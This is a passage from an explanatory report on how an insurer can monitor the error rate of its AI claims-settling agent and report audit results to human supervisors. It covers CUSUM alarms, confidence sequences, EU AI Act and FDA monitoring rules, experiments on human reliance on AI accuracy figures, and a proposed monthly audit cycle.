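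With a fixed discount, the insurer also makes no use of knowing when a new version arrives. On that day, it could multiply the old counts by 0.2 instead of 0.8. If there were 8 errors in the next 200 checks, the estimate after one month would be 12 errors in 400, or 3%, compared with 2.4% under the usual discount.

### A running total with an alarm

Fading updates an estimate but doesn't tell the insurer when to act. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does. It compares two possible error rates, here 2% and 4%, and keeps a running total of the evidence for the higher one:

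$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n), \qquad x_n = \begin{cases} \ln\frac{0.04}{0.02} \approx 0.69 & \text{if output } n \text{ is wrong}\\[4pt] \ln\frac{0.96}{0.98} \approx -0.02 & \text{if it is right}\end{cases}$$

An error is twice as likely at a 4% error rate as at 2%, so it adds a lot to the total. A correct output is only slightly less likely at 4%, so it subtracts a little. The total never falls below zero, so a long good record can't offset later errors and hide a decline. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 3. Starting from zero, five errors within 27 checks are enough to trigger it.

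At a true error rate of 4%, the total takes an average of about 290 checks to climb from 0 to 3 and trigger the alarm. Its average rise of 0.0079 per check would imply about 380 checks, nearly two months, but the floor shortens the wait by cancelling some of the falls. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the alarm takes about 25 checks, or four days.

The test also gives false alarms, and the choice of threshold is a trade between those and delay. These are approximate averages:

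| Alarm threshold | Checks needed to notice a doubling | Time between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170 | 5 months |
| 3 | 290 | 17 months |
| 5 | 540 | 12 years |

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If the insurer responds to every alarm with 390 extra checks, costing 2,340 dollars, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would add about 330 dollars a month in false alarms. It would also catch a doubling of the error rate 120 checks, or 18 days, sooner. An undetected doubling costs an extra 80,000 dollars a month, so the earlier alarm would save about 48,000 dollars if the insurer could go straight back to the old version. The lower threshold would pay for itself if the error rate doubled even once in 12 years. This calculation assumes that staff keep taking alarms seriously after several false ones. They may not, which is a reason not to lower the threshold further.

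The insurer can also get faster alarms by testing complex claims separately. Suppose the error rate doubles only on complex claims, from 11% to 22%, raising the overall rate to 3.1%. The test on all claims, with its threshold at 3, would take about three months to detect the change. The insurer could instead check 100 complex claims a month and run a separate test on them, with steps calculated for 11% and 22% and a threshold of 4. That test would detect the change in about 20 days, with a similar frequency of false alarms, because errors are common enough among complex claims that each check gives more information about the error rate.

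Improvement takes longer to detect than decline. A mirror-image test for a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% adds only 0.01 to the score for each correct output, so even with no errors it needs 296 checks to reach the threshold of 3. If the true error rate is 1%, the test takes about 730 checks on average, which is more than three and a half months. Supervisors who rely on spot checks will therefore tend to stay wary for some time after an agent has improved.

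### Looking at the results every day

Repeating an ordinary statistical test each month, as many organisations would, raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses new data, the chance of at least one in a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Recalculating a 95% confidence interval from all the data so far reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Over 12 equally spaced checks, the interval has about a one in five chance of excluding the true rate at least once, and with unlimited checks it is certain to do so eventually. The 5% applies to a single check planned in advance, so an insurer that watches a dashboard and acts on the first alarming figure runs a higher risk of a false alarm.

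A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that avoids this problem. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every look, however many looks there are. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against each possible error rate $p$. After $w$ wrong outputs and $r$ right ones, the gambler betting against $p$ has

$$M(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 q^{w}(1-q)^{r}\,g(q)\,dq}{p^{w}(1-p)^{r}}$$

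dollars, where $g$ is an opening belief about the error rate. The fraction measures how much better that whole belief predicted the results than $p$ did. If $p$ is the true rate, the game is fair, and a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. The interval contains every $p$ for which the gambler has less than 20 dollars.

The protection makes the intervals wider. With the opening belief from the earlier examples (5%, weighted as 20 cases), the results are:

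| Checks and errors | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 checks, 4 errors | 0.55% to 5.0% | 0.3% to 6.3% |
| 2,400 checks, 48 errors | 1.5% to 2.6% | 1.2% to 3.1% |

Unlike an ordinary interval, this one lets the insurer stop checking as soon as it is narrow enough, or order more checks after a worrying week, without invalidating the result.

This kind of sequence assumes a constant error rate, so the insurer should start a new one whenever it knows the agent has changed. Otherwise the interval will combine data from both versions. Even a new sequence would typically need about 600 checks to rule out 2% when the true rate is 4%, twice as many as the cumulative sum test. But the chance that it will ever wrongly rule out a true rate of 2% is at most 5%, while the cumulative sum test is certain to give a false alarm eventually. A supervisor would therefore do better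 to use the cumulative sum test for early warning and the sequence for estimating a stable version's error rate.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to watch for these changes. Its duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether adding a line to an agent's instructions would count as a significant change.

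The duties fall on both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limits, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Under Article 15, providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the accuracy must stay appropriate throughout the system's lifecycle. Under Article 26, deployers must assign competent overseers, monitor the system according to the instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

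Article 72 requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. It is in a different chapter from the postponed articles, and Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, treats it as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the monitoring is meant to test compliance with requirements that don't apply until 2028, so it is unclear how much providers have to do before then.

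None of these articles sets a maximum error rate, a number of outputs to check, or a deadline for noticing a decline. The word "actively" probably means that a provider can't just wait for complaints, but a provider could argue that 20 checks a month were proportionate to the risk. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, and this guidance could fill some of the gaps.

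A harder problem is who establishes ground truth. The insurer knows, or can find out, what a claim should have paid, while the agent's developer usually can't. Yet the duty to analyse performance falls mainly on the developer, which may use data from deployers, and the insurer has to pass on information only "where relevant". An insurer covered by EU financial-services rules on internal governance would meet its monitoring duty by following those rules. Both companies could therefore comply with the law without anyone measuring the current error rate. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines a similar imbalance in who must deal with over-reliance. Regulators may also struggle to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with the oversight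 requirement.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed drift in medical devices in draft guidance. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its warning that performance "may change or degrade over time" and its advice that manufacturers should generally plan to monitor devices after sale. The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising it a priority for the coming year.

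Monitoring AI medical devices after sale may soon matter more. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA also asked for ideas on how to detect drift in both a device's inputs and its outputs (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*).

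Accepting more uncertainty before sale is reasonable only if the monitoring can find problems quickly. A hospital that confirmed 200 diagnoses a month would need about six weeks to notice that a 2% error rate had doubled, as the insurer would. Fifty hospitals pooling their results could notice within a day, provided the device had got worse at all of them and someone established the true diagnoses promptly.

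## How to report audit results to supervisors

An audit helps only if supervisors know its result, believe it and act on it. Suppose the insurer's supervisor lets every settlement through because they think the agent gets only 1% of claims wrong. A report that gives the true overall rate of 2% should lead the supervisor to check everything. A report that gives separate rates for complex and routine claims should lead them to check only the complex ones. Both reports are correct, but the second is worth $18,000 a month more. That figure assumes supervisors respond sensibly to what they read, which people in experiments often don't.

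### One overall accuracy figure

An overall accuracy figure can correct a supervisor's belief about how often the AI is right, but it doesn't show which outputs to doubt. It also may not change the supervisor's behaviour. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) had 281 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation. Others also read that the system was 75% accurate, and some of these were given an analogy as well, such as a comparison to the reliability of a five-day weather forecast.

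Telling people the system's accuracy made no clear difference to how often they followed it. Their final decisions were right 54% of the time without the figure, 55% with it and 48% with an analogy to explain it. They would have scored 70% by always following the system. In a second study, 248 people saw analogies to weather forecasts, French trains and a covid vaccine, and relied on the system about equally with each. Gaole He and colleagues suspect that people understood the figure but overestimated their own skill. In a pilot, people working alone got only 43% of the applications right.

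Higher accuracy figures may have some effect on how often people agree with a model. He and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Yin and others in which people given no accuracy figure agreed with a model in about 75% of their final decisions. Figures of 60% or 70% didn't change that, and figures of 90% or 95% raised it only to about 80%. But Lu and Yin found that a single figure could replace an impression people had formed from how often they and the model agreed.

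These studies used simple prediction models, but newer work finds a similar gap. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time were right 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing its answers. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate. The people in all these studies would have done better by relying on the AI more, whereas a claims supervisor who checks nothing already relies on it too much. The experiments show that people may not adjust their reliance when given a correct accuracy figure, but they are a poor guide to how much such a figure would change that supervisor's reliance.

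### Figures by type of case

Reporting error rates for each type of case can correct supervisors' estimates of the overall rate and also help them tell reliable outputs from unreliable ones, because it shows where the errors are. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this approach with 225 people in three domains. Descriptions of how a model performed on subgroups of cases helped people both correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

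*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several levels of information in one experiment. After ten practice cases, 272 participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 80% of them, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
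| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy, and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the groups in the last two rows did significantly better than people without an AI. The gains are small, and the researchers recruited the group without an AI separately, so that comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the 80% figure made people follow the AI more often in general, while the two more specific formats showed them when to follow it.

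The specific formats also did harm when they were misleading. The researchers chose the AI's eight wrong predictions so that four came with high confidence and high accuracy on similar people. On those four, people who saw the AI's confidence had 2.8 times the odds of following it compared with people who saw only its prediction, and people who saw its accuracy on similar people had 1.9 times the odds. On the other four, both formats made people less likely to follow the AI. An insurer that reports a 1% error rate for routine claims should likewise expect its supervisor to miss more of the errors in those claims.

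Separate figures for each type of task are most useful when an agent takes on new work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A supervisor moving from motor to medical claims therefore needs the medical figure on the first day.

### Single cases with their outcomes

Worked examples can help supervisors tell correct settlements from wrong ones by showing what a wrong one looks like. Li and Steyvers provide the best evidence that people learn from cases. Their participants who worked with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its mistakes in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

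But those participants saw right and wrong answers in equal numbers. A monthly audit report would probably show only the errors, and a supervisor who has just read perhaps a dozen of them may think the agent is much worse than it is. In the vessel experiments, one failure sharply lowered people's estimates. The insurer could print the error rate above the examples and set each wrong settlement beside a similar one that the agent got right. That layout is a reasonable guess that someone should test.

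### The AI's confidence on each output

A confidence score helps a supervisor choose what to check to the extent that it separates right outputs from wrong ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each one alone, then saw an AI's suggestion labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched the outcome (high and right, or low and wrong), and by 2 points when it didn't.

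Fregosi and colleagues call these conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", which makes the result sound easier to achieve than it is. A perfectly calibrated AI is still wrong on a fifth of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, so calibration cannot make all of its advice the helpful kind. Everyone also received the same advice on each puzzle, so differences between puzzles may explain part of the gap.

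Well-calibrated confidence scores don't necessarily make people better judges. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people practised identifying blasts, a type of immature blood cell, while an AI's probabilities were shown to them. Their own calibration improved only if they had seen the worse-calibrated of two sets of probabilities, and they became little or no better at telling the cells apart.

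Showing supervisors the reasoning behind an output may not help them catch a very reliable agent's rare mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions, with advice from an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. When people could see how the aid calculated its scores, they no longer wrongly rejected the weaker aid's advice more often than the better aid's. But seeing the calculations did not stop them from accepting the better aid's rare mistakes, probably because they checked its advice less.

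An audit can make an agent's confidence labels more useful by attaching a measured error rate to each. For the agent that marked only a fifth of its errors as doubtful, the supervisor should see an error rate of 8% beside "doubtful" and 1.7% beside "sure".

### A comparison with the supervisor's own accuracy

If supervisors ignore a reliable AI because they overestimate their own ability, the report also has to correct that overestimate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little.

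*Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people use such comparisons. Students judged which way dots were moving. Alone, they got about 95% of easy trials right but only slightly more than half of hard ones. They could ask for advice from an algorithm they knew was right 70% of the time on both kinds, so the best strategy was to use it on all the hard trials and none of the easy ones.

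In an experiment with 162 students, people asked for an algorithm's advice on 8% of easy trials and 30% to 40% of hard ones, depending on their training. It was sensible to ask more often on hard trials, but they should have asked on far more of them. Half of the students also saw summaries of their own accuracy on each kind of trial, which made no overall difference. Among those who had practised only on easy trials, the summaries reduced requests from 24% of trials to 15%. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used the summaries to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

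In a further experiment, all 65 participants saw the two accuracies side by side, and half were also told the best strategy. Those who were told the strategy requested advice on 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who learn to assess themselves more accurately may also still make the same decisions. Liu reanalysed a study in which a tutorial on logical reasoning helped people judge their own performance but did not improve their answers when the AI's advice was wrong.

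The most useful comparison for a claims supervisor is probably the record of their disagreements with the agent. People in Sieck and Arkes's study misjudged this kind of record badly, even after enhanced calibration feedback. The supervisor could settle some claims without seeing the agent's decision, and an independent adjuster could rule on the claims they decided differently. The supervisor would then see how often the adjuster agreed with the agent.

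### Accuracy figures that go out of date

Many supervisors will first see the accuracy figure in the provider's instructions, which dates from before deployment. Suppose the insurer's dashboard shows "99% accurate" because the agent got 5 of 500 test claims wrong. Even on the day of the test, the 95% interval for the error rate ran from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Since then, the insurer may have installed a new version, and the claims may have become harder. A supervisor who believes the dashboard will check nothing, even if the true error rate is now 2%.

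The supervisor would correct this belief slowly from experience. If they give the figure the full weight of its 500 cases and then update correctly on each new outcome, their estimate will take about 500 new outcomes to rise to 1.5%, or two and a half months at 200 random checks a month.

People seem willing to drop an old accuracy figure when they see newer evidence. In experiments by Yin and others, the effect of stated accuracy disappeared once participants saw how accurate the model had been on their own cases. But supervisors who see no outcomes have nothing to replace the old figure with. When Schlicker and colleagues told participants that an AI was 96% accurate, most of those participants missed its decline.

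Every figure should therefore come with the information a reader needs to tell whether it still applies. A report on the insurer's October claims might look like this:

| October claims, agent version 4.1 | Complex | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Checked at random | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Estimated error rate | 11% | 1% |
| 95% interval | 6% to 19% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
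| Supervisor's forecast | 1% | 1% |

The month and version show when the figures go out of date. The number of claims settled shows what the figures cover, and a note should list any claims that auditors could not have selected, such as small automatic payments. The intervals matter most for the routine claims, because one error in 100 checks could mean an error rate so low that checking every routine claim would be a waste, or one high enough that it would clearly be worthwhile.

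*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people make better decisions when an estimate comes with an interval, and that labels with calibration information help clinicians judge how far to trust a model. It mentions these findings only in passing, so the support for intervals is weaker than the support for figures by type.

When the agent's version or instructions change, the software should immediately label the old figures as belonging to the previous system. Supervisors can still use them as a starting point but give them less weight.

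### A monthly cycle

The insurer could combine these elements into a routine that it repeats every month:

1. Before seeing any results, supervisors write down the error rate they expect for each type of claim. Experiments give some support for asking for a number instead of a trust rating. Asking in advance is an inference. It should stop supervisors from deciding afterwards that they knew all along.
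2. Adjusters settle a random sample of each type without seeing the agent's decisions. Software compares their answers with the agent's original settlements, because settlements that the supervisor has already corrected would make the agent look better than it is. Evidence that people drift towards answers they have seen supports the blind check.
3. The results go to supervisors by type, with intervals. Experiments support the first part better than the second.
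4. Software scores the supervisors' forecasts. Calibration feedback has improved people's judgements of their own answers, but its use for forecasts of an AI's error rate is an inference.
5. The insurer changes its checking rules. In the example, every complex claim now goes to the supervisor. The rule follows from the costs, but people may not apply it, since the students in the last dot experiment neglected a strategy that they had just read. It seems safer for software to put the claims in the supervisor's queue.

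Nobody seems to have tested the whole cycle on working supervisors over several months.

The score in the fourth step can be the squared gap between the forecast $p$ and the observed error rate $o$. If the true rate is $q$ and adjusters check $n$ claims, its average value is

$$E\big[(p-o)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

As with the Brier score, supervisors do best on average by writing down the rate they believe. The last term reflects luck, which typically moves the observed rate about 3 percentage points from the true rate in 100 complex claims, so the supervisor's 10-point miss is clearly a real mistake. In 100 routine claims, the typical gap from luck is 1 point, as large as the mistake of a supervisor who says 2% when the truth is 1%. The insurer should pool about a year of routine checks before scoring those forecasts, because with 1,200 checks the typical gap falls to 0.3 points.

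### Objections to the cycle

The most obvious objection to audits is the work they take. If a blind check costs 12 dollars, 200 checks a month cost 2,400 dollars. In the example, the supervisor goes from checking nothing to checking complex claims after the first report, which saves 38,000 dollars a month. One month of that saving pays for more than a year of audits. Later reports save little unless something has changed, so an insurer with a stable agent could reasonably run smaller audits and accept that it will take longer to notice drift. An office with only 300 claims a month would have to check most of them to get the same precision, and would do better to pool results with other offices that use the same agent.

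Small samples can also lead supervisors to overreact. If 1% of routine claims are wrong, a monthly sample of 100 will contain two or more errors about one month in four. A supervisor who infers a 2% error rate from two errors will check all 9,000 routine claims, although they aren't worth checking. The tendency to update at about half the ideal rate might prevent this, but it would be unwise to rely on that bias to correct the overreaction.

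A better protection is to base the rules on the combined record, with old checks losing a fifth of their weight each month. If the error rate in that record is 1%, two errors in the new sample raise it only to 1.2%. Pushing it above the threshold would take at least four errors, which chance alone produces about once in 50 months.

Managers may use the scores to punish people. Suppose the insurer reprimands supervisors whenever an audit finds more errors than they forecast. A supervisor who correctly believes that 11% of complex claims are wrong would be safer forecasting 16%, because the error rate in a sample of 100 would exceed that only about one month in 20. The squared score rewards honesty only if nothing else depends on the forecast, so the insurer should keep the scores out of decisions about pay and promotion. Participants in the studies by Behzad and colleagues and by He and colleagues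 received small bonuses for correct decisions, so the results can't show how people behave when a score threatens their job.

Auditors may also have a stake in the result, for example if they work for the manager who bought the agent. A supervisor who is about to be proved wrong has a reason to argue over borderline cases. If 4 of the 11 errors on complex claims are borderline and the supervisor gets them removed, the reported rate falls from 11% to 7%. The insurer can make the result harder to influence by defining an error before it draws the sample and by having auditors report to someone outside the claims department. Disputes should go to a person who knows neither the forecast nor which answer came from the agent. The report should also state how many cases were disputed, so that readers can calculate the error rate with and without them.
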